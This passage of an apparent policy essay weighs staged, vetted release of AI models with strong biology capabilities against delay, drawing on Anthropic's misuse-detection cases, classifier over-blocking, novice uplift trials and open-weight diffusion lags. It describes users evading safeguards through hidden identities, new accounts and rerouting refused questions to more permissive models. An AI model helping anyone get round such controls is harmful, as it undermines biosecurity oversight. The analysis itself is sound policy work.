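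Governments can also use access controls to exclude people. The Commerce Department reportedly told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable, regardless of their work or record. Vetting is also likely to burden small laboratories more, because a team of five faces much the same paperwork as a drug company with a compliance office. A university in a poorer country may have no record that an American company knows how to check, or may be in a place the company does not serve. Both groups can now download many biological design tools without asking anyone, and they would lose the most if future tools were available only to vetted users.

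Wain-Hobson has little sympathy for the complaint. All the researchers in Anthropic's five cases had tried to hide their identities and get around the company's restrictions, and he thinks scientists build trust partly by identifying themselves. He also thinks academics have judged risky virus research badly when left to themselves. Scientists have offered to govern their own work, and The Cipher Brief's *Assessing the dangers of AI and biosecurity* reports that more than 90 signed a pledge to conduct AI-aided research safely. Some biosecurity experts told the outlet that governments must do more.

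The physician Céline Gounder (2026) notes in *Anthropic report* that the company acted voluntarily and that no legal guardrails exist. Companies therefore already decide who may do what, and public rules with published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce their power. Making everyone wait would still leave power concentrated, because the developer's own staff would have the capability while nobody outside did. The argument about concentrated power is strongest against private decisions that a refused researcher cannot challenge.

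### Which conditions the arguments oppose

The four arguments do not all apply to the same conditions. In the table, each kind of monitoring is a condition that a developer must meet before release.

| Argument | Use monitoring | Synthesis screening | Biosurveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of delay | Hardly opposed, if it is ready at launch | Opposed, if lawmakers are slow | Strongly opposed |
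| Hard steps are physical | Opposed as unnecessary | Favoured as a control, and arguably as a condition | Favoured as a defence, opposed as a condition |
| Indefinite ban | Not opposed | Opposed, if every supplier must take part | Strongly opposed |
| Concentration of power | Opposed, because the host becomes a gatekeeper | Hardly opposed | Opposed only for as long as the wait lasts |

Only the most sceptical version of the laboratory argument, in which AI adds almost nothing to the danger, counts against every condition on release. Wilke comes close to this view. The concentration argument counts against any arrangement that lets a host decide who may use a model, and therefore also against any rule that forbids open-weight release. The harm from delay and the risk of an indefinite ban count mainly against making biosurveillance a condition of release. A person could accept both objections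 and still support SecureBio's proposal for independent tests before release, because a developer can pass those tests within months if the testers are ready.

### The if-then alternative

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) offers an alternative to both a general hold and simple trust. The National Academies advise the American government on science. Their committee examined whether AI could design molecules such as proteins and toxins, modify existing pathogens, or design a new virus from scratch. It found that AI could design simple molecules, but that existing tools were far from able to create a novel self-replicating pathogen.

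The committee therefore recommended what it called an "if-then" strategy, to be run by the Department of Defense and the government's AI Safety Institute. Officials would continually watch for stated warning signs, each of which would trigger a closer look. AI models need large, good datasets, so new data can be an early sign of a capability that no one has built yet. If researchers established clear links between viral sequences and the severity of disease, for example, officials would test whether AI models could predict severity. If a model could predictably generate a new virus able to replicate, they would assess the risk of its use in weapons. Research would continue in the meantime. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* presents this as the strategy's main appeal, because officials would respond to what they can observe instead of restricting science based on a guess.

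In the committee's examples, the "then" step is more evaluation, and no example obliges anyone to withhold a model. The signs are also open to dispute. When the phage researchers announced their 16 working viruses later in 2025, officials could reasonably have disagreed about whether a 6% success rate counted as "predictably" or whether viruses so close to a known one counted as new. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke, commenting on the study in *Science*, concluded that the ability to compose viral genomes now exists without the governance to steer it.

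If a warning sign appears one year before a dangerous capability and a safeguard takes four years to build, starting work only when the sign appears leaves three years without protection. An if-then rule therefore suits steps that a company can take within days, such as tightening a filter. It comes too late for an open-weight model that is already published, and work on a national system for detecting outbreaks has to start before the sign appears.

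## Releasing in stages, with vetted users and defenders first

An if-then rule does not specify who builds the defences that must exist before a warning sign appears. Supporters of staged release would give a new capability first to the people who could build those defences. Release and monitoring would then advance together, with detection tools built early in the release rather than required before it. OpenAI and Anthropic both now handle their strongest biological capabilities roughly this way, though they took the steps in different orders.

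### OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes

OpenAI began with specialists. In April 2026 it introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for research in biology and drug discovery, and in May it announced a programme for people who work on biodefence. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names some of the first partners. Fourth Eon Biosecurity develops software that screens DNA orders by what a sequence does, so it can also catch new designs. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory designs and tests possible treatments for emerging threats. CEPI, an international coalition for epidemic preparedness, wants to speed up vaccine development. Qualified developers from any country can apply, and OpenAI pays for access for those it accepts.

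In June OpenAI published a wider strategy, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026). It has five parts: access for trusted defenders, faster development of medical countermeasures, early-warning systems, better diagnostics and response, and measurement of both risks and benefits. OpenAI expects similar capabilities to spread, and wants its partners to have strong defences ready before less responsible people can use those capabilities. For early warning, it offers to help expert teams with metagenomic sequencing and finding unusual patterns in clinical, genomic, agricultural and environmental data. The plan contains no dates or numerical targets, so outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the defences are keeping pace with the models.

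Anthropic gave the public immediate access to its model but restricted its use for biology. In June it launched the model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards passed most questions about biology and chemistry to a weaker model. A small group of cyber defenders got Claude Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted. Anthropic expected to admit some biomedical researchers within weeks, but both models then went offline for a time because of government restrictions. In late August Anthropic announced that it had enrolled its first life-science participants, in partnership with the US government. All other biologists and chemists still had to use its less capable Opus models.

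Anthropic has since opened a Life Sciences Verification Program, through which researchers can apply for access to more advanced biological capabilities. According to the company's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic offers its strongest model for biology only to organisations it has vetted through this programme or a similar one for cybersecurity.

The argument that early access speeds up monitoring applies only to users who work on monitoring, and not all vetted users do. A company developing a cancer drug may be trustworthy without helping to detect outbreaks. Anthropic's programme is open to life-science professionals in general, while OpenAI's biodefence programme fits the argument better because it selects people for the protective tools they plan to build. There is still a good reason to give other users early access, since vetting lowers the risk of misuse and lets useful research go ahead.

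### From application to revocation

Organisations apply to OpenAI for access. OpenAI looks for institutions with a suitable mission, the necessary expertise, and their own rules and safeguards. Its intended applicants are government science teams, national laboratories, universities, companies and non-profit biosecurity groups. Approval covers particular kinds of work. Government partners, for example, get access for a defined mission and for authorised users, and experts review the scientific results. OpenAI does not approve dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger property, such as the ability to spread more easily.

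Vetted users may still ask for something the company did not approve, and a model open to the public has millions of users whom nobody has vetted. Companies therefore also use classifiers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes these as smaller AI systems that detect when someone asks for help with a protected task or when the model is about to give a harmful answer. Anthropic writes a set of rules, called a constitution, that separates protected subjects from permitted ones. It uses the rules to produce training examples, trains the classifier on them, and tests whether people can get round it. As a safety margin, it sets the boundary so that the classifier also blocks some questions that are very probably harmless.

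When a classifier blocks a question to Fable, a weaker model answers instead, and the user sees a notice. This fallback is less frustrating than a refusal, but it protects the public only if the weaker model is much less capable in biology. In June the fallback was Opus 4.8, and by August it was the newer Opus 5. In Anthropic's test of designing new proteins that bind to a target, the later Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards switched off, while Mythos 5.1, which only vetted organisations may use, scored 79.1%. As the weaker models improve, they need their own biology filters, or the fallback will offer little protection.

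Some misuse becomes visible only over many messages, so Anthropic keeps all traffic to its Mythos-class models, including Fable, for 30 days, even for business customers. It logs every time a staff member looks at the data and has promised not to train models on it. For companies that object to leaving confidential research with a supplier, Anthropic is developing a system that keeps the messages on the customer's own infrastructure and runs automatic checks there.

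Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company investigates accounts. Leads come from detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. Investigators work out what a user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user is. They then ban the accounts and use what they learned to improve the safeguards. OpenAI can likewise narrow or withdraw a partner's access. Losing access is a serious penalty for a laboratory that applied under its own name, whereas an anonymous user can try again with a new account.

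### What Anthropic's monitoring caught

The five biology cases in which some scientists thought Anthropic had overreached come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). Anthropic believes no private company had published evidence of this kind before.

| Research | Claude's part in it | Effect of the biology classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that could help chikungunya virus spread or escape immunity | Later edited research write-ups | Blocked the original grant application |
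| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Weeks of help with planning, data analysis and writing | Kept the work on two of Anthropic's weakest models |
| How orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, escape immunity | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | Did not block it, because the stated aim was to weaken the virus |
| A catalogue of venom components for painkillers and other drugs | Helped build the catalogue and software to improve the molecules | Let most of it through |
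| Redesign of several toxins, described as mainly therapeutic | Helped with the research and with progress reports | Let most of it through |

In the chikungunya case, the classifier blocked the application, and investigators learned far more than the classifier could. The application came from apparently civilian researchers but described work at a military research institute. Anthropic looked further and found a platform serving dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. It banned the accounts and informed other AI companies and government authorities. The platform's operator was back within days. Some questions that Claude refused went to a more permissive model from another company, so a refusal by one company did not stop researchers from getting an answer elsewhere.

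The bird-flu case is better evidence that the safeguards can reduce harm. Anthropic judged that the models available to the researcher gave mostly clerical help, far less than its stronger models would have given. But that is the company's own estimate, and the research was at a very early stage. The orthopoxvirus application is less reassuring because Opus 5 wrote it, and Fable 5 was passing blocked biology questions to Opus 5 in August. Falling back to Opus 5 may prevent the most advanced help while still giving a professional a great deal of help.

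Anthropic designed the classifier to stop novices from getting help with known biological weapons. It was not meant to cover new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons, so the two toxin projects went ahead largely unhindered. The company eventually banned the researchers for using Claude from countries it does not serve. It could not have banned them on that ground if they had done the same work openly in a country it does serve.

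Nobody has established that any of these researchers wanted to cause harm. Anthropic describes them as working scientists and withheld their names, institutions and countries, partly to protect them, so outsiders cannot check its suspicions. A vetting programme can collect the evidence Koblentz would want, such as publications and funding, before a user asks their first question. Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot both allow the benefits and prevent the harm in highly technical work, and that trusted-access programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. Anthropic runs such a programme, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning is sound because honest and dishonest researchers can send the same request.

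The cases can't be used to estimate how much misuse the monitoring missed. Anthropic chose them because they were notable, and none of the biology cases involved a Fable or Mythos model. The company also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it regards as adversaries and found about 35 research efforts. CNN reporter McPhillips describes all 35 as potentially concerning in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, but Anthropic said that most were ordinary civilian science and some had notable dual-use potential.

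A company could measure how much its monitoring misses by asking trusted testers to pose as suspicious users and counting how many of them its investigators find. Until it does, published cases are evidence that monitoring can catch some misuse, but we can't calculate from them what share it catches.

### The cost in blocked questions

pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from researchers when Fable 5 came out and they learned that questions about biology and chemistry would go to an older model. According to Anthropic's early figures, all safeguards combined intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average understates the effect on biologists, who ask about biology far more often than most users do. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* adds that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped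 in the middle of a task.

On 7 August Anthropic introduced a retrained classifier, which in the company's own tests sent about 85% fewer biology questions to the weaker model. Patients could now ask about symptoms and lab results, students could ask about biology, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. But Anthropic still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, and acknowledged that Fable remained unusable for professional biology research or drug development. The update removed most of the nuisance for the general public but did very little for the scientists whose work is the main argument for release.

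An example with invented numbers shows why better classifiers cannot solve the whole problem. Suppose users ask a million biology questions in a week, and 100 of them come from people planning serious harm. A classifier catches 95 of those 100 but wrongly blocks 5% of the rest, or about 50,000 legitimate questions. If retraining cuts the false alarms by 85% and the classifier still catches the same 95, it wrongly blocks about 7,500. That is still about 79 legitimate questions blocked for every harmful one, because harmful questions are so rare. Many of the 7,500 will come from virologists and toxicologists, whose questions most resemble dangerous ones. The company can help these researchers by finding out who they are and relaxing the filter for them.

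Anthropic's cybersecurity programme shows how much a user's level of access can matter. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each of ten simulated cyber operations. The safeguards for ordinary users blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. The safeguards for defenders with basic access blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Those for professional security testers blocked none, and the model completed 34. A similar test of the biology programme, using legitimate research tasks, would show scientists what they gain by applying.

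Anthropic defends the broad filter by arguing that perfecting the classifier before launch would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. With the filter, programmers and most other users could start in June. But biologists could not use the model's full abilities until Anthropic had a way to vet them, and most were still waiting at the end of August. For biology, staged release therefore worked much like requiring monitoring first, though the wait was shorter than it would have been for a national detection system because Anthropic could finish the checks itself.

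### Project Glasswing, and whether biology has patches

The most successful example of defenders going first comes from cybersecurity. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations that protect important software. It later added about 150 partners in more than fifteen countries. Help Net Security reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their systems between April and July. Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software between April and October. More than 33,000 of the flaws were of critical or high severity.

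These are counts of flaws found, which may not all have been repaired. Still, the partners had a clear way to turn early access into protection. Someone who finds a flaw in a program can tell its maker, who writes a correction, called a patch, and sends it to users over the internet, often within weeks. An attacker who gets a similar model later has fewer flaws left to exploit.

Nobody can patch the human body in this way. A vaccine comes closest, but developers can't finish one until they know which virus it has to target. Even if they meet the 100-day target, factories then have to make the vaccine and health workers have to give it to people one at a time. By then, a virus that spreads as fast as Omicron would already be widespread.

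Discovery also has different consequences in the two fields. A security team that finds a flaw can start fixing it, but a virologist who finds a change that would make a virus more dangerous has produced knowledge that an attacker could use, and there may be no fix. Such knowledge can also help defenders. Anthropic notes that the bird-flu research could help people recognise a dangerous natural strain early. But that requires health agencies to collect samples and look for the strain, while an attacker can read the research as soon as somebody publishes it.

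Some biological defences are software, and their makers can update them quickly. A DNA supplier could install a better version of Fourth Eon's screening program, and a public laboratory could improve the program it uses to search sequencing data for unfamiliar microbes. These updates are the closest equivalents to a patch, and early access to a strong model could well speed them up, but they only improve systems that already exist. A better screening program doesn't help if a supplier doesn't screen, and no analysis can find a pathogen in a city where nobody takes samples. OpenAI concedes much of this when it writes that "Biology is physical" and that progress depends on laboratories, manufacturing and public health services.

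Physical work also slows attackers, so the comparison with software is not entirely unfavourable. A defence is ready in time if putting it into use takes no longer than the defenders' head start plus the time an attacker needs after gaining access. Suppose, for illustration, that defenders get the model three months early and an attacker would then need twelve months of laboratory work. A screening update that takes six months would be ready nine months before it is needed, while a detection system that takes four years would be 33 months late. A head start of a few months makes little difference to the detection system's delay, and automated laboratories could shorten the time an attacker needs.

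Checking applicants is also harder in biology. A security team can show that it owns or maintains the system it wants to test, and Anthropic can limit its permission to that system. A biologist works on organisms that nobody owns, and the same experiment may help develop a vaccine or a weapon. The company therefore has to rely on the applicant's institution, record and stated purpose. These are good evidence for most applicants, but a state programme can supply a respectable institution and an innocent purpose. Anthropic notes that the Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Vetting therefore works best against lone individuals and small groups without a scientific record, and worst against the attackers with the most resources.

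OpenAI's programme has not yet produced results that can be compared with Glasswing's. In May and June, OpenAI described what partners intend to do with GPT-Rosalind, but it reported no dangerous orders stopped or outbreaks found earlier. The programme was only weeks old then, so the lack of results is not a sign of failure. But the claim that early access will strengthen biological detection is still a forecast, and the experience with software supports it only weakly.

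### Who decides when access widens

OpenAI and Anthropic set up these programmes voluntarily, and each writes its own rules. McPhillips notes that AI companies are largely policing themselves, since Congress has so far been unwilling to regulate them and the Trump administration has worked to undermine state rules. A competitor can offer the same capability without vetting anybody. The chikungunya case suggests that determined users would notice such a competitor, so the public gets little more protection than the most permissive model of similar strength provides. Anthropic told CNN that it would like a lawful and verifiable way for companies to pace their releases together.

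Staged release also works only while a company hosts the model. Staging access to GPT-Rosalind or Mythos does not restrict the many biological design tools that are already open.

The company that sells a model also judges whether it is safe enough to sell. In April Anthropic said it hoped to release Mythos-level abilities to all its users eventually, once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse, and in June it decided that its safeguards met that condition. Anthropic had some outside evidence for the cybersecurity safeguards. Participants in a programme that rewards people for finding weaknesses spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a general way around them, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic replied that no safeguard is likely to be perfect and that it aims to make evasion slow and difficult enough for its staff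 to detect. That is a reasonable standard, but the company applied it to its own product, and people who would bear the consequences of a mistake had no say in how much risk should remain.

Anthropic also has a possible conflict of interest in biology. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, a Reuters story, reports that the company plans early-stage drug research in areas that traditional firms find financially unattractive, and that it bought the biotechnology startup Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock. It also has a physical laboratory, although a spokesperson said this was not for drug discovery specifically. In June the company reported that Mythos 5 had sped up parts of its protein designers' work about tenfold. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* presented further results in August, when outside scientists could not use its most capable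 model for life-science research. A drug company that applies for access may therefore be asking a future competitor for permission. Even if Anthropic never rejects anyone for commercial reasons, a rejected applicant cannot be sure of that.

Outsiders do take part in some decisions. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applicants for its least restricted cybersecurity access. OpenAI works with outside groups that test its models before release, and with American and British government institutes. These arrangements can expose a bad model or applicant, but they do not determine when a company should expand access from a few hundred vetted users to many thousands, which is the decision staged access depends on.

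A company could publish its conditions for each stage in advance. It might require that testers fail to obtain dangerous help in at least a stated share of attempts, that the filters block no more than a stated share of legitimate research questions, and that investigators find most of the suspicious accounts that testers create. It could also wait to admit the next group until the screening and detection tools its partners are building are in everyday use. This would give people who want monitoring to come first much of what they want, but the company's sales would then depend on the work of DNA suppliers and health agencies, which it cannot hurry.

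## What holding back a model prevents, and for how long

A company can hold a model back until DNA suppliers and health agencies are ready. The delay prevents harm only if the model would have added to the danger, and only until people can get similar help elsewhere. Someone who thinks AI adds almost nothing to the danger has no reason to wait even a month. Even someone who thinks it adds a great deal may see no point in a four-year wait if a free model with the same abilities will appear within a year.

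### Novices in the laboratory

The most direct evidence on the danger comes from a randomised trial of 153 novices, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited people around Boston, most of them undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. About half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Both groups received only safety training and had to choose their own materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones.

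The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a type of virus used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. Together they resembled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and Hong and colleagues treated the middle three as the core. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

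The range is so wide because very few participants finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw, they calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing).

The partial results lean towards a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they finished about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so a very large effect is unlikely, but it is still possible that there was no effect.

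A gain of that size matters more if it applies to every step. To use invented figures, a novice with a 50% chance at each of five steps has about a 3% chance of completing them all. If AI raises the chance at every step to 60%, the overall chance rises to about 8%, but if it raises only one step, the overall chance stays below 4%. The trial looks closer to the one-step case. The clearest gain was in cell culture, which more than half of the internet group managed anyway. In DNA assembly, a much harder task for the participants, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials.

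### Novices and models at a computer

AI made far more difference to work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and programming problems from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times as accurate, but the second percentage is only about three and a half times the first, and they label the interval around 4.16 as one for an odds ratio.

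On practical virology questions, novices with AI scored 27.7%, novices without it 5.1%, and experts 22.2%. The comparison with experts is not quite fair, because they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question while the novices had ample time. In one long virology task, AI made no clear difference. The novices had already received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this removed the advantage of using AI to find it. Mistakes in running the task also made the result harder to interpret. Language models working alone often did better than novices using them, so people could have gotten more out of the same models. About nine in ten participants with AI reported little difficulty getting relevant information despite the models' safeguards.

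*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on a set of laboratory problems, with the models working as agents with software tools rather than helping a novice. One task was to design pieces of DNA that a supplier could make and a laboratory could join together. Another was to write a program for a robot that moves liquids between containers. Biologists with doctorates or similar experience averaged 33% on the design task and 20% on the robot task, while the best models scored 100% on both. The models did worst on a task concerning DNA screening but still beat the median expert. The experts had at most five hours per task. They needed programming skills as well as biology, so some of their failures were programming mistakes.

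Liu and colleagues then ran programs written by OpenAI's o4-mini on a real robot. A person set up the equipment, told the model where the materials were and passed back any error messages. The robot assembled the intended DNA in all three attempts. The procedure was routine and used a commercial kit, but the robot did the careful liquid handling that Hong's novices had to learn to do by hand.

SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index, which combines results on several such tests, has been rising, but some newer models score below their predecessors because they refuse more questions. The index therefore reflects both a model's ability and how often it refuses. A company deciding whether to publish a model's weights should care mostly about ability, since refusals may not last. The tests are also becoming too easy to distinguish the strongest models. When SecureBio examined early versions of GPT-5.5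 in April 2026, they beat every expert score on its knowledge tests, though results on longer practical tasks were less conclusive.

### How both results can be true

Tests at a computer begin with a clearly stated problem, but a novice in a laboratory has to notice the problem, describe it and judge whether the answer makes sense. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write most benchmark questions, in technical language that a beginner would not know how to use. A novice may also spend a week acting on a wrong answer that a biologist might spot at once.

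Tacit skill is also part of the explanation. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think less of its help, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. So a beginner may get only part of the benefit of a model's expert knowledge. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, still describes the gap between computation and physical laboratory work as a significant constraint.

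The trial's design could also make its result misleading in either direction. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and let participants do the tasks separately instead of as one project. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and they were beginners in biology, so the result is weak evidence about a trained biologist working outside their own speciality, who can recognise a mistake and already has the manual skills.

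Hong and colleagues' result is also weak evidence about newer models. The research group Epoch AI rates models' general ability on its Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's o3, which participants could use from the start, scores 147, and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scores 158. That 11-point gap is larger than the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Hong and colleagues warn against reading their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

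Companies have had to make decisions without waiting for better evidence. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. Zhang and colleagues report that one factor was the company's own trials, in which the model notably helped novices work out how to acquire biological weapons. Opus 4 was also among the models in Hong's trial, where AI did not significantly increase completion of the core tasks. The two findings are compatible because Anthropic tested planning and Hong tested execution. Anthropic was being cautious about an uncertain risk, and its decision is not evidence that an Opus 4 user could have made a weapon.

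On present evidence, language models from 2025 gave novices a good deal of help with information and probably a little with laboratory work. That is a reason to put safeguards on a hosted model, but a much weaker reason to withhold it entirely until an outbreak-detection network exists. Later models could strengthen the case for withholding, especially if they can run laboratory equipment themselves.

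### How quickly others catch up

Withholding a model protects people for the length of the diffusion lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its availability in models nobody controls. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

| What Epoch AI compared | Published | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
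| General ability | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General ability | May 2026 | About 4 months |
| Understanding furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyber capability | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The general figure for how far open models trail the leading ones is probably too low. The newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* explains that Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older leader in at least 5% of statistical resamplings, which is a generous standard. Companies also keep some of their strongest models private, so the true gap may be larger than released models suggest. The LessWrong analysis *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

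Epoch AI's own scores support the same conclusion. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, in April 2026. It scores about 152, above GPT-5 (August 2025) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025). Based on those central estimates, the lag was between five and eight months.

None of these comparisons is about biology. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* cites the four-month figure in warning that only a few closed models have the strongest refusals. Even the best open-weight model refused fewer than half of the paper's dangerous questions. But how far open models trail varies by subject, and the lag in biology could be longer or shorter than the lag in general.

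Even seven months is short compared with the time it takes to build defences. If a national outbreak-detection system takes four years to build, holding a model back until open-weight models catch up covers about a twelfth of that time if the lag is four months, and about a seventh if it is seven. In the earlier worked example, which used invented figures, waiting 24 months for monitoring saved $7.2 billion compared with immediate release. If an open-weight model with the same dangers and benefits appeared after six months, only those six months of waiting would save anything, and the saving would fall to $1.8 billion.

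Withholding a model could lengthen the lag. Developers can train a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, a method called distillation, which Epoch AI has discussed as one way for open-model companies to compete. They cannot do this with a model that stays private. This is an argument for holding back, but the published lags do not show how large the effect is, because they mostly compare models that companies did release.

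The lag also ends sooner for some people than for others. The largest open-weight models need expensive or rented computers. According to Epoch AI, models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of leading models within a year. A person with money and technical skill may therefore get a withheld capability several months before a person with an ordinary desktop computer.

### Why one open release ends the wait for everyone

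If ten companies can build a capable model and nine withhold it, the tenth can still make the capability widely available by publishing its weights. Agreement among American companies would not be enough, since many of the strongest open-weight models in Epoch AI's data come from Chinese developers such as Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Weights can also spread without the developer intending a general release. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) notes that Meta's Llama model leaked online one week after the company began giving it to researchers on request. Staged access is therefore much safer when vetted users send questions to a hosted model than when they receive a copy of the weights.

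People can remove the safeguards from published weights, often cheaply according to Bernardi and colleagues, so tests before an open release should measure what the model can do without safeguards. Even these tests may underestimate what the model could later do, because people can add better software tools or new techniques years after its release. A developer who publishes weights therefore has to judge in advance what others may build on them.

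### Using the time before a capability spreads

Bernardi and colleagues distinguish measures that change what AI can do, or who may use it, from adaptation, which reduces the harm from a capability that has already spread. They argue that the first kind becomes less effective as training gets cheaper. By one estimate, OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. A rule tied to a fixed level of ability would have to cover more and more small developers, and eventually perhaps individuals.

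Adaptation can make harmful use more difficult, limit the first harm if someone tries, or reduce the damage afterwards. In biology, synthesis screening does the first, protective equipment can do the second, and outbreak detection mostly does the third.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the period between a capability's appearance in leading models and its wide availability an adaptation buffer, during which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She accepts that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, but thinks that trying to prevent a fixed capability from ever spreading would require increasingly intrusive controls and still fail. Her examples of how to use the time in biology include DNA screening, stockpiles of protective equipment and better disease detection.

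Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay open releases, and researchers can forecast capabilities earlier, so that preparation starts before the capability exists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that forecasters give 12 months' warning, open models lag by six months, and their developers agree to wait another 12. Defenders then have 30 months to prepare. A screening law that takes two years would be ready six months early, and a detection system that takes four years would be 18 months late. Without the warning and the extra delay, the law would be 18 months late and the detection system 42 months late.

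The 12-month delay is the hardest part of that sum to get, because every capable developer has to agree to it. A government can pursue earlier warning on its own. Toner admits that the buffer may still be too short if AI advances very quickly, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation more dangerous.

She also thought the buffer had already begun for novices and known pathogens, citing OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. By January 2026, the open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's general index, above o3 and Claude Opus 4. If biological ability followed general ability, the buffer for models of that strength has ended, and holding back another such model would no longer keep the capability from anyone. The argument for withholding still applies to capabilities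 that the next models have and open models lack.

### Biological design tools spread differently

The lag between closed and open language models is a poor guide to biological design tools. University groups build many of these tools and publish them with their papers, and most of the potentially dangerous tools in the inventory that Chan and colleagues cite were fully open. Fully open tools have no lag, because their first public version is available to everyone. Design tools also take little computing power to train, so a rule aimed at the few companies with the largest computing clusters would miss most of the people who make these tools.

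Competitors may take longer to match a withheld biological model if it was trained on data that is hard to obtain. Language models learn largely from text that many companies can collect, but a tool that predicts how a protein behaves may need measurements from thousands of experiments. NTI expects gaps in data to widen the divide between open and proprietary biological models. A company that produces its own measurements might keep its lead for years, since a competitor would have to repeat the laboratory work.

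General-purpose models can make open tools more useful to an unskilled user, because an agent can choose a tool, run it and explain the result. Withholding a strong agent may therefore keep some people from using open tools well, but it won't stop an expert who already knows how.

### Controlling the data before training

If a tool becomes public on the day it is finished, a control has to come earlier. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black et al., 2026), published in *Science* in February 2026, proposes that governments restrict access to a narrow band of data about pathogens. More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls of this kind. The reasoning is that computing power and programming skill are now widely available, while producing good biological data is still expensive and requires expertise.

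A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sorts biological data into five levels of restriction, according to how much the data would probably add to a model's dangerous abilities. The lowest level, which contains the vast majority of biological data, would have no restrictions. The highest covers data that link changes in potentially pandemic viruses to greater danger for people. Between them, the controls increase from recording who downloads what, to checking identities, to approving each use.

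For the most sensitive material, researchers would run their programs in a secure computing environment instead of taking a copy of the data away, and staff would check the results before anything left. Health researchers in England already analyse patient records this way, although nobody has shown that such a system can handle very large AI training runs. Developers could not remove the raw weights of a model trained on the most hazardous material, so the proposal would rule out open-weight release for a small group of models while making it less worrying for the rest.

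Bloomfield and colleagues want the rules to be written by an independent board, separate from the agencies that fund the research. It would have guaranteed deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal, and its rules would cover private laboratories as well as those with government grants. Restrictions would lift for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, when sharing data quickly does the most good. These provisions address several complaints about companies that decide alone who may use a model.

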